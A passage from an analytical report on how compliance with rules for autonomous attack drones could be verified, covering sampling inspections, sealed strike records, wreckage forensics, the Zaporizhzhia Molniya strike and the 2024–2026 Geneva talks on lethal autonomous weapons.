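where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* drones from *a*. They therefore have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the state had altered only ten, the same sample would find one 46% of the time, and inspectors would have to check 258 drones to raise that to 95%. Whether ten altered drones matter is a political question, but under Paul Nitze's standard of militarily significant breaches they might not.

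A much larger fleet doesn't require a much larger sample. If 5% of a million drones were altered, 60 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. That is encouraging because, according to Kallenborn, Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. But the record-keeping would grow with the fleet, since every drone needs its own key or some other way to identify it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which deals with small drones in managed airspace, warns that keys and verifiers may be difficult to manage at scale.

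Inspectors could sample the security chips in the same way before anyone fitted them to drones. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing one in every thousand finished devices. Someone who had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production would then have a 63% chance of being caught.

These figures assume that the check always recognises an altered drone. If it did so only half the time, the 96% in the first example would fall to about 79%. If every altered drone had a hidden computer as well as an approved one that sent the reports, the figure would fall to zero, however many drones the inspectors sampled.

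The inspecting state would also have to choose the drones itself and allow only a short time for each reply. With an hour's notice, a technician could restore the approved setting on the 60 chosen drones and change it back afterwards. Remote attestation is better than a visit in this respect, because the inspecting state can request a reply without advance notice.

### Drones that nobody declared

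Sampling covers only declared drones. A state could declare 1,000 drones with attestation chips and build another 5,000 without them, and the declared fleet would still pass every check.

Nuclear inspectors also worry about secret facilities, but enriching uranium takes specialised equipment that is hard to hide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Kallenborn notes that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He doubts that the traditional focus on what states produce and acquire can work for such weapons.

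Even a small hidden stock of drones could matter. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones to strike long-range bomber bases deep inside Russia, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. Humans had chosen the targets, and the drones could continue to them if jammed, so the attack is compatible with a rule against selecting new targets after link loss. But 117 drones is roughly one in 10,000 of a fleet of a million, and an army could leave that many off a declaration without anyone noticing.

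A treaty could make hidden drones riskier to use by requiring every armed drone of a given class to carry a registered chip. Possessing such a drone without the chip would then be a breach, whatever its fallback setting. Inspectors could prove the breach without recovering the drone's software, but they would have to get hold of the drone and establish whose it was.

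## Attack records and wreckage: checking after a weapon has been used

After a drone attack, the attacker has the files on the operator's console, and the side that was attacked has whatever remains of the drone. Either might show whether a person chose the target, even if no inspector had ever seen the drone's software. In 2013, Mark Gubrud of Princeton University and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, worked out a way to use the attacker's files. They wrote their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, argued for examining wreckage in 2025.

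### Proving that a person gave the order

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, with exceptions for some defences against incoming missiles and shells. They did not expect inspectors to enforce the ban by reading software, because they thought it "virtually impossible" to confirm that a program had no autonomous option and expected armies to find the attempt far too intrusive.

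They proposed instead that a state should show, for each of its attacks, that a person chose the target and ordered the strike. Gubrud (2014) argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such, but possible to verify a requirement that a human decides on each use of force.

It is fair to call inspecting all the software on a drone "virtually impossible", but that is too strong for inspecting a small checkpoint in front of the weapon. The owner could still replace the checkpoint after the inspectors left, and a record of each attack would help with that problem.

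The operator's console would save the video and other data shown on its screen, along with the operator's commands. A camera would film the operator's hands on the controls. The file would also contain codes for the operator and for the commander accountable for the attack. Each might have to carry their code in a physical key, without which the weapon would not work. Only a short segment of this material, ending with the order to attack, would count as the official record, and the attacking state would keep it.

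A device on the weapon would separately detect a missile launch or gunfire, record the time, and compute a hash of the weapon's own data.

Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The film of the operator's hands was meant to make forgery laborious, but it is less effective now that anyone can generate a convincing video of two hands and a console. The scheme therefore depends on sealing the film before the state has a reason to fake it.

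### Sealing the record

The seal would come from a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study. When the order is given, the box would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann called the hash and time together a "use of force identifier". Inspectors from an international organisation set up by the treaty would visit periodically to collect the identifiers and check that the boxes worked. If the state later handed over a record with even one altered frame, its hash would not match the one the inspectors already had.

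The hash offers full protection only once the inspectors have it. Until then, the box sits in a building that the army controls, and if the army could open the box without leaving a trace, it could replace both the record and the hash. With monthly visits, the box would have to resist tampering for up to a month. A sealed record can also be false from the start, if the operator staged an order using a simulator and the box recorded it.

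Immediately after the engagement, the console would also send the identifier by radio to the weapon, where a second glass box would store it. Inspectors could then confirm that the order came before the shot and that this weapon had been in contact with this console.

The organisation would hold no video, names or technical data. A thief who stole its database could still learn from the time stamps when and how often each console had attacked, so Gubrud and Altmann are not quite right that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish". The harm would be modest, since the other side usually knows when it has been attacked.

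They also wanted a state under inquiry to be able to reveal some details of an attack and withhold others. A single hash of the whole record doesn't allow this, because nobody can check it without the whole record. Computer scientists usually solve the problem by hashing the parts separately and then hashing the results together:

*U* = *H*(*H*(video), *H*(order), *H*(names), *H*(weapon data))

where *H* is the hash function and *U* goes into the glass box. The state can hand over the order along with the hashes of the other three parts. The inspectors hash the order, combine the four hashes and see whether they get *U*. They then know that the order belongs to the sealed record, without having seen the video or the names. As with a short list of settings, each part would need a secret number added to it to prevent guessing.

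### Who may ask for a record

In the 2013 scheme, the treaty organisation could request the record of an attack if it had enough evidence to suspect that a weapon had acted on its own. A year later Gubrud added the possibility of a quota of random checks.

Altmann (2024) returned to the scheme in *Verification Is Possible: Checking Compliance With an Autonomous Weapon Ban*, an article for the website Lawfare that kept both routes and added some practical details. The organisation would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. Live monitoring would be unacceptable, because it could hamper operations and leak information to the enemy. Grounds for a challenge might include a reaction that seemed too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more independent groups than the army plausibly had operators for. The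 organisation could also collect witness accounts and search the internet.

Altmann also proposed a faster way to deposit the hashes. Consoles could send them to a national server, and the organisation would download them from there over a secure channel. With hourly downloads, an army would have an hour to fabricate an order rather than a month.

He expected the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. Storage should cost little. Two minutes of video at five megabits a second takes up 75 megabytes, so the records of 10,000 attacks would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The cost of a glass box would not be negligible on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once, but the box on the console can be used for thousands of flights.

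Altmann described a lack of political will as the main obstacle, but he also saw technical work left to do. He wrote that researchers still had to study how states might cheat, and that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack would need their own rules. Small attack drones are weapons of this kind.

### What wreckage can reveal

A drone's owner cannot control what happens to it once it comes down on the other side's territory. Kallenborn points out that armies that use many drones also lose many, and that investigators can collect the remains. They may recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the parts of captured weapons to their makers.

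Hardware alone can sometimes show whether a drone attacked autonomously. A drone that has no means of receiving orders very probably attacked without them. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but considers the presence of one inconclusive. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, in a new Russian cruise missile, but concluded only that its use "may indicate" AI.

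Kallenborn also suggests watching how drones behave. Hundreds of drones acting at once are unlikely to have an operator each, though an army could have programmed them to follow fixed routes. If they all changed course in response to something unexpected, that would be stronger evidence of autonomy. Intercepted messages might reveal plans to use autonomous weapons, and an army's training and doctrine might show whether such plans were plausible.

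Intercepted messages may be better evidence of a drone's fallback setting than its behaviour is. When jamming cuts off the operator, a drone flying on to a target the operator picked and a drone searching for its own target both act without an operator and can react equally fast, so they may be hard to tell apart. But someone has to tell the crews which setting to use, and an order to thousands of soldiers to select "search and attack" would be hard to keep off the radio.

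Without access to the drone or its records, a dispute over how it was used can remain unresolved. Kallenborn gives the example of a United Nations report of March 2021, which alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology.

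Kallenborn thinks forensics will yield useful clues, mainly in combination with other evidence, but he doesn't regard it as a complete solution. Investigators often have reference copies of the memory of commercial drones, but not of military ones. Advanced drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves to keep it from an enemy.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts concluded that nobody was steering it. It had been flying in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined carried cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator's link. The computer in the drone that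 struck the city was not encrypted, and the experts found terrain pictures that the drone could use to stay on course and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had sent the drone towards that particular petrol station, and that the drone was reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

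This is close to the best result Kallenborn could have hoped for. The missing antenna is the strongest evidence. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable doesn't need an antenna either, but it has to carry a spool of cable, which investigators would notice. The reading of the code is harder for outsiders to judge, because they have to trust experts from the country under attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but the pictures don't show what program the computer was running.

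Even if every detail is right, the drone may not have broken the example rule, which applies only *after link loss*, because it had no link to lose. Negotiators would have to close this gap, perhaps by treating such a drone as having lost its link at launch. They would then have to decide whether the operators had already chosen the target, which forensic work on the computer cannot settle. If the target was the petrol station, the drone only chose where to hit it, much as a guided missile may aim for a tank's engine. If the target was a propane tank, the drone chose it.

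Most drones that could break the rule will have an antenna, since they rely on an operator until the link fails. Investigators would need to read the stored fallback setting, which requires an intact memory. According to Meduza, some of the Russian drones in these attacks failed to explode and stayed largely whole. Suppose one recovered drone in twenty has a readable memory. Investigators would have to collect about 1,200 drones to read 60 settings, which would probably be enough to expose a forbidden setting carried by 5% of the fleet. That is realistic in a war where armies use millions of drones, but it would no longer be realistic if the owner encrypted the memory, which any army has good reason to do anyway.

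### Seventy-five seconds

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for a weapon in contact with its operator. After link loss there is no live order to record, so the attacker's file has to show an earlier one for the same target. An invented example shows what this would involve:

- **14:02:10.** An operator marks a lorry on a road and orders the attack. The console seals the record, and the drone confirms that it has received the order.
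- **14:02:40.** Jamming starts and the link fails.
- **14:03:25.** The drone explodes against a lorry 800 metres further along the road.

Investigators can immediately check whether the recorded times and positions are consistent. The chosen lorry would have had to average about 38 kilometres an hour to travel 800 metres in 75 seconds, which is plausible. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 1.25 kilometres in the 45 seconds after the link fails. If the explosion was three kilometres from the drone's last reported position, a clock is wrong, a position is wrong or another drone made the strike.

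But the distances would fit equally well if the drone had lost the chosen lorry and attacked the one behind it. Investigators would need evidence from both sides to tell which happened.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Permitted strike | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed order | Attacker | Marks the lorry that the drone hit | Marks something else, or does not exist |
| Time of jamming | Side under attack | Later than the order | Earlier than the supposed order |
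| Drone's own log | Whoever finds it | One target from order to impact | A new target after 14:02:40 |
| Remains of the lorry | Whoever holds the ground | Match the operator's video | Match a different vehicle |

The jammer's log shows when the jammer was transmitting, but not whether its signal was strong enough to break this link. The console can fill that gap by recording the last message it received from the drone. Together, the two logs would make it risky for an army to invent an order afterwards, because the army wouldn't know exactly when the other side could prove the jamming had begun.

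The scheme needs one change to work here. The console should send the identifier to the drone with the order, at 14:02:10, so that the drone already holds it when the link fails. If the console sends it after the engagement, jamming will block it, and a lawful strike will lack the proof of contact that the scheme relies on.

Destroyed drones are a more serious problem. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposed that the weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station store the data and compute both hashes. In the example, the drone can send data only until 14:02:40. The record of the last 45 seconds, when it would make any forbidden choice, stays in its memory and is probably destroyed with it. The attacker can then use its file to prove that an operator chose a lorry, but not that the drone kept to that target. The remaining evidence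 is the wreckage of the lorry, and as with sea mines, the people who reach it first may not preserve it because they have more urgent things to do.

If the operator's video shows one lorry and the remains belong to another, the drone broke the example rule. One such case would not show whether the drone was hunting or its tracker had made a mistake. A series of cases might, because tracking errors should mostly lead a drone to hit vehicles near the chosen one that look like it, while a hunting drone will also attack where no operator had ordered a strike.

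### Records that are missing or false

Some records will be lost by accident, because shells hit control stations and equipment breaks. A treaty could tolerate a small share of losses, but if it allowed 5%, an army that made 10,000 strikes after link loss could hide up to 500 breaches by claiming their records were lost. Negotiators could keep the share very low by requiring consoles to send an encrypted copy of each order to a second site within an hour. A missing order would then be hard to excuse and could itself count as a breach.

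An operator could also create a sealed order for every vehicle on the screen before the link failed, so that any target the drone later found for itself would probably match one. Inspectors could detect this by counting orders, since an army that lodged fifty for each strike would stand out. Allowing each drone only one open order at a time would be simpler.

The side that recovers a drone can also lie about its settings. Its technicians could change the setting to "search and attack" and then show the drone to the press. If the owner had registered a hash of the approved settings, everyone could see that the drone's settings no longer matched, but not who had changed them. A log that the drone signed with a protected key would help show which setting it had in flight, as long as the captors had not extracted the key.

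Random checks could help find violations that nobody suspects. If 1% of strikes broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them. Inspectors would have to start from a list of strikes supplied by the side under attack, or require the owner to account for each drone that did not return. They could not sample from the list of lodged orders, because it would omit any strike made without an order.

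Neither list would be complete. Many strikes kill soldiers in places nobody can reach for weeks, and survivors may have no reason to think the drone was different from earlier ones. The reported test of "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar became public only about two years later.

### When a state refuses

The treaty organisation can check records only if the state hands them over. Altmann expected a state to do so to demonstrate its compliance, a reasonable expectation in peacetime or of a state that has done nothing wrong. Gubrud and Altmann listed private talks, formal consultations and the United Nations Security Council as ways to handle serious suspicions, with withdrawal from the treaty as a last resort. The Security Council would be little help against its five permanent members, because each has a veto.

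Experience with challenge inspections, in which one state demands a check on another at short notice, is discouraging. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that states have rarely used them, and that United Nations inspections took a long time to arrange after the first allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria. Ifft wanted states to treat a challenge as a normal way to clear up doubts rather than as an accusation, but that will be hard to achieve between two armies at war.

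A request for records has some advantages over an inspection. Nobody has to travel to the front, and the state can choose which parts to reveal. The hash also remains useful for years, so a government that refuses during the war can be asked again afterwards, and a later government might want to answer. But inspectors need to visit the glass boxes to check that they still work, and an army that bars inspectors throughout a war can tamper with the boxes freely. Remote downloads would at least show the date a console stopped reporting.

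Investigators can examine wreckage without the attacker's consent, as Ukraine did when it opened Russia's Molniya drones. This may be the only way to check the weapons of an army that refuses all cooperation.

### Soon enough to matter?

To meet Paul Nitze's standard, states must find out the truth before the cheating side gains a strategic advantage, according to *The New START Verification Regime* (Gottemoeller, 2020). Rose Gottemoeller was a senior American negotiator of the New START treaty.

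Record requests on Altmann's timetable would usually fail this test. An army that set its drones to hunt on the first night of an offensive might not have to produce a record until the following year. Wreckage can provide evidence much sooner. The New York Times published its account of the Zaporizhzhia strike 49 days after it happened, and Ukraine had found similar drones before then.

Suppose that investigators need seven weeks to establish that an enemy has changed its fallback settings, and that their own army needs another week to respond. The cheating side would have the advantage for about 4% of a four-year war, but for the whole of a six-week war. Finding a breach afterwards can therefore meet Nitze's standard only in a long war, and only if the other side can recover and read drones that show the breach.

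Gubrud and Altmann made a different claim, that the prospect of exposure would deter states from cheating. Gubrud called the scheme "a sufficient deterrent" and left the detection of large secret programmes to national intelligence services. Deterrence depends on what happens after exposure, and Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that judging whether a state has broken a treaty is essentially political, because leaders must decide whether ambiguous evidence is good enough and whether the breach matters. Kallenborn, who expects less than Gubrud, thinks investigations backed by sanctions could strengthen norms and deter especially flagrant use but would not stop autonomous weapons altogether.

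If one army cheated, the other could most quickly remove the advantage by setting its own drones to hunt as well. That might satisfy Nitze, who was concerned with the balance between two sides, but both armies would then be using the weapons that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

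## The Geneva talks: what states have agreed and what they say about checking

Inspectors can only check commitments that states have made, and states have come closest to making one about autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva. Since 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a sentence. From 2024 to 2026 the group met for 30 days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

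### What the December draft would require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, contains no clause on link loss, but several of its measures would affect a drone that had lost its link.

One provision of the draft says that states should make sure they can deactivate autonomous weapons in time "and/or" fit mechanisms that make a weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", an army could comply with only a radio-operated off switch, which an enemy could disable by jamming the link. It could also comply by fitting a self-destruct mechanism, but that would help after link loss only if losing the link triggered it, and the draft specifies no trigger. Unlike Amended Protocol II on landmines, the draft also sets no deadline and no permitted failure rate.

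Another measure is that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, the limits and instructions it carries, without human intervention. Suppose an operator launches a drone with instructions to hunt for tanks inside a ten-kilometre box if its link fails. When the link fails and the drone starts hunting, it has not changed its parameters, because a human gave it those instructions before launch. The measure would stop the drone from leaving the box or teaching itself to attack lorries, but it would allow the fallback setting "search and attack".

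Türkiye read the clause similarly. According to a United Nations transcript of the last afternoon of the talks, it stated for the record that weapons may perform autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. Its examples were self-protection and navigation, but its wording would also cover a hunt authorised in advance.

The draft would also have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. These limits would apply whether or not the link was working, so a drone with a 30-minute limit would have to stop hunting after 30 minutes. Instruments can also measure these things. But the draft contains no numbers, so an army could set its own limit at ten hours and a thousand square kilometres and say that it had complied. In the debate on human control recorded in the United Nations' *Group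 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, and presented this as a reason for governments to accept the draft.

In the same debate, delegations discussed an edit more relevant to link loss, under which people would keep the ability to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". A drone that has lost contact with its operator would have trouble meeting that standard. Singapore objected that the wording implied constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. Israel opposed wording that could suggest continuous supervision. The ICRC, one of the leading advocates of new rules, does not insist on a live link either. It said that the law does not necessarily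 require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects in a particular attack.

Russia, which opposes new rules, proposed the wording that came closest to naming the problem. It wanted to restore a sentence from the group's 2019 report that lists risks for states to consider when they design, test and deploy these weapons, including the "risk of loss of control of the system". But a state could consider that risk and still choose any fallback it liked.

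### What survived in September

Officially, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch stopped the clock that afternoon, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Bargaining in the last week changed much of the text.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters | Survived as paragraph 36(d) |
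| Deactivation and/or self-destruction | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| No making, buying, storing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Chairman removed it on 3 September |
| Legal review of significant modifications | United States rejected it on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | In the July draft, but gone from the final report |

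The deactivation clause probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, urged states to keep the ability "to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. After the session, Human Rights Watch listed the provisions that states including Russia and the United States had weakened, and the deactivation clause was not among them, though the list may not be complete.

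Very probably, no one added international inspections or a rule on link loss at the end. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes the summary of the adopted report that in den Bosch gave to a preparatory meeting the following week. He listed a definition, the applicable law, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but mentioned neither inspections nor communications.

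The paragraph on making and storing weapons would have mattered most to an inspector. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy these when they no longer needed them. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

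Without such a paragraph, the elements mostly govern how an army uses its weapons. If an inspector found a thousand drones in a depot set to hunt for targets after losing their link, they would break no rule because nobody had launched them. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany and New Zealand expressed regret or concern about the deletion. Germany put on record that it still considers production, stockpiling and transfer an integral part of any future negotiation.

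The loss of "traceability" would make it harder to investigate an attack. A representative of Nottingham University had proposed defining the term as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Investigators would need these records to tell whether a drone had stayed on the lorry its operator chose. A duty to keep them would not have obliged a state to show them to anyone, but without that duty a state may have no records to hand over later.

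### A capability that is switched off

The report's definition may be more useful for verification than any of its measures. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without operator intervention (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL:Talk!, 2026).

A few hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of this definition. It depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them. A weapon with the capability also remains within the definition when an army uses it only to damage objects.

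A drone that is set to "return" but has "search and attack" in its menu of fallbacks falls within the definition. Changing one digit would make it search and attack, so it is capable of doing so in any ordinary sense, whatever its current setting. A drone that only sends pictures to an operator and carries no target-recognition software falls outside the definition. A drone that has this software, but also a checkpoint that blocks every shot without a new human order, is harder to classify. It probably falls outside too, provided that nobody can easily bypass the checkpoint.

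The definition does not say how easy it must be to add a capability before a weapon counts as having it. A drone that needs only a keystroke to enable the capability surely has it, and one that needs a new circuit board probably does not. A drone whose owner can load the software from a server in ten minutes falls between these cases. Counting it would make almost any armed drone with a modern processor a lethal autonomous weapon system, but excluding it would let an army keep its drones outside the definition by waiting until just before a war to load the software.

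Even so, a test of capability suits inspectors better than a test of settings, because the owner can change a setting as soon as the inspectors leave. To test capability, they can look for recognition software, or for a wire that lets the autopilot fire the weapon, which usually take longer to remove or restore. The drawback is that the definition covers many drones whose owners use recognition software only to help an operator, and those owners will resist any strict duty attached to it.

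For now, the definition bans nothing. An army may own and use a weapon that meets it, as long as the use is lawful. The definition would matter to an inspector if a later instrument set a technical requirement for every such weapon, such as a lock on weapon release.

Any rule on link loss depends on what it means for a human to have chosen a target, and In den Bosch's statement also helps clarify this. The definition excludes some weapons that attack a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have determined. He explained that personnel must have identified the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon a category and it selects which objects in that category to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon. On this reading, a human has chosen the target if the instruction is to attack "that column of tanks", but not if it is to attack "any tank in this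 valley". This is close to the strict reading in the American directive on autonomy in weapons, and no delegation objected when he asked for comments. But it is only the chairman's recorded understanding, and the report leaves states free to revise the definition.

Several states thought that the exclusion left a loophole. In the debate of 31 August, according to a United Nations transcript, Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of a target loses value the longer a weapon flies and the further it goes. Brazil, Pakistan and New Zealand had similar worries, and Brazil suggested tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. An order to strike a column of tanks may be sound at noon, but by one o'clock the tanks may have left and civilian lorries may be on the same road. The understanding that In den Bosch read out four days later contains no time limit, so negotiators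 would still have to decide how long a human choice remains valid after the link fails.

Sari also points out that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the final version requires only that they operate together. In a network, one drone might find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might confirm it as a target, and a second drone might attack it, and these roles could change from minute to minute. An inspector who opened the second drone and found no recognition software would have examined only one part of the system. If the drones can still communicate with each other after losing contact with their operators, the second can keep receiving targets that no human has seen.

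### Lawyers, tests and inquiries at home

The December draft leaves all the checking to the state that owns the weapon. Under the draft, when that state studies, develops, buys or adopts such a weapon, its lawyers should decide whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The wording follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that many states have joined but Türkiye has not. According to a United Nations transcript of the 3 September debate, Türkiye asked the group to delete the phrase taken from that article. The United States wanted to remove the word "must". Türkiye later joined the consensus on the understanding that each state conducts reviews under its own obligations.

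A legal review could catch a dangerous fallback setting if the lawyers asked what the drone does after link loss, how long it waits, and who can change those settings. But the review takes place inside a ministry, and nothing in the draft requires a government to publish it. The draft only encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, bearing national security and commercial secrecy in mind. A government could take part fully by describing its review procedure without mentioning any weapon.

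A separate clause said states should review any modification to an existing weapon that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Switching a fleet from "return" to "search and attack" would fit that description well, so this clause was the most likely to bring a changed fallback setting under legal review. It was also one of the most disputed. The United States said it could not accept the clause, and Russia called what was apparently the same one redundant and asked to delete it. Britain thought the wording confused the legality of a modification with its effect on the weapon as a whole. Brazil considered the paragraph absolutely central and recalled that the United States had once suggested alternative language, so the United States may have objected to this version rather than to the idea.

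Even a strong version of legal review would be awkward to apply to a setting that crews can change before every flight, because no army will consult a lawyer each time. A careful reviewer would have to examine every available setting when the army first acquires the weapon, and assume that soldiers will eventually use the most dangerous one.

The draft next says that states should test and evaluate these weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use in operational environments. Small drones now face jamming in such environments, so an army that tested them seriously would learn how the fallback behaves when the link and satellite navigation fail together, but it would have no duty to tell anyone else. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the July draft's version of these requirements essential, because people cannot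 control a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict.

The draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have broken the law of war. It does not require them to report to other states, so an army that suspects its enemy of letting drones hunt for targets would have to wait for that enemy to investigate itself. On 3 September, In den Bosch shortened what was apparently this clause, so that it kept the essentials "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

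### What governments say about outside checks

Türkiye came closest to stating a position on verification. Before joining the consensus, it declared that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Two governments could still agree to let each other inspect a small part of a weapon, but the declaration suggests that Türkiye, a leading maker of armed drones, would object to such a proposal in Geneva.

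Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves the "specific forms and methods" of human control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It did not mention inspections, but inspectors would have little to check if every state could choose its own standard. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, Russia and the United States both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

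When the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views in 2024, the United States said that it strongly supported a role for international organisations and civil society in "observing and contributing to international discussions". Support for that role does not imply support for giving them access to weapons. In the September exchanges over legal reviews, the American delegation objected to particular duties and to the word "must", but did not discuss whether another state could verify compliance with them.

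In its September statements, China welcomed progress and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not mention verification. Pakistan's opening remarks on the revised draft were about finding a compromise and did not mention it either. India wanted measures that armed forces could put into practice and raised the risk that weapons might be diverted to others, but did not mention outside checks. These omissions do not show that the three countries oppose verification, especially since nobody has proposed it. But all three sponsored the reports-only text in the 1995 landmine talks, so there is no particular reason to expect them to ask for inspectors now.

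The Europeans' silence is a little more surprising, because France and Germany had supported fact-finding missions in 1995. Neither proposed anything similar when responding to the revised draft in September 2026. France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, which may explain the silence. Britain spoke at length about control but described it as something a state exercises over its own forces and equipment. Austria called for a negotiating mandate and warned against "a myriad of national approaches", but it did not suggest who would check compliance either.

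Statements from two campaign groups did not propose inspections either. Human Rights Watch wanted states to keep the provisions on human control, deactivation, traceability and accountability. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wanted the measures for human control to become obligations rather than options, which would give an inspector clearer rules to check.

### The case for a treaty without inspectors

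Supporters of a treaty have reasonable grounds for not waiting until verification is solved. A treaty changes the legal advice, manuals and procurement rules that most armies use, even without foreign inspections. It also gives engineers and soldiers a standard they can hold their own superiors to. Human Rights Watch has long pointed to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as a precedent. That treaty relies on annual reports rather than routine inspections, yet its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines.

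Bangladesh told the group that states rarely limit weapons out of goodwill, and do so when a limit serves their security better than the weapon does. If that is right, a state that benefits from a rule has its own reason to obey it, with or without inspectors. Bangladesh concluded that states should negotiate soon, before the technology and the military situation overtake what they have already agreed.

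The history of the American rule on link loss supports the case for a binding text. The Pentagon dropped the rule in 2023 without needing any other government's agreement. If the rule had been in a treaty, the United States would have had to withdraw, seek an amendment or break the treaty to drop it, and each of those is more public than issuing a new edition of a directive.

Some rules that campaigners want would also be easier to check than a fallback setting. The ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Investigators could often tell from a crater whether a drone had hit a tank or a bus, although they would still have to show that the drone was autonomous and had been aiming at what it hit. A rule about link loss would be harder to check, because a permitted strike and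 a forbidden one can destroy the same tank. States left both ICRC proposals out of the July draft.

The opposing case is strongest for weapons that win battles. An army that forbids its weapons to hunt for targets after losing their communications link gives up some attacks every time the enemy jams it. An enemy that breaks the same rule undetected gains an advantage. Commanders who suspect the enemy of cheating will be tempted to cheat first, and the Geneva texts contain nothing that would reassure them.

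The Mine Ban Treaty is also evidence for this side. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving. All five border Russia, which had never joined. They went through the formal procedure instead of quietly laying mines, so the law did shape their behaviour. But it stopped restraining them once they feared a neighbour that it did not bind, and inspections among the members would not have changed that.

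In September, Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States objected to wording that it thought went beyond its obligations. Neither based its opposition on verification. A perfect inspection method would resolve an objection that analysts raise more often than these two governments did, and both could still oppose a treaty for their other reasons.

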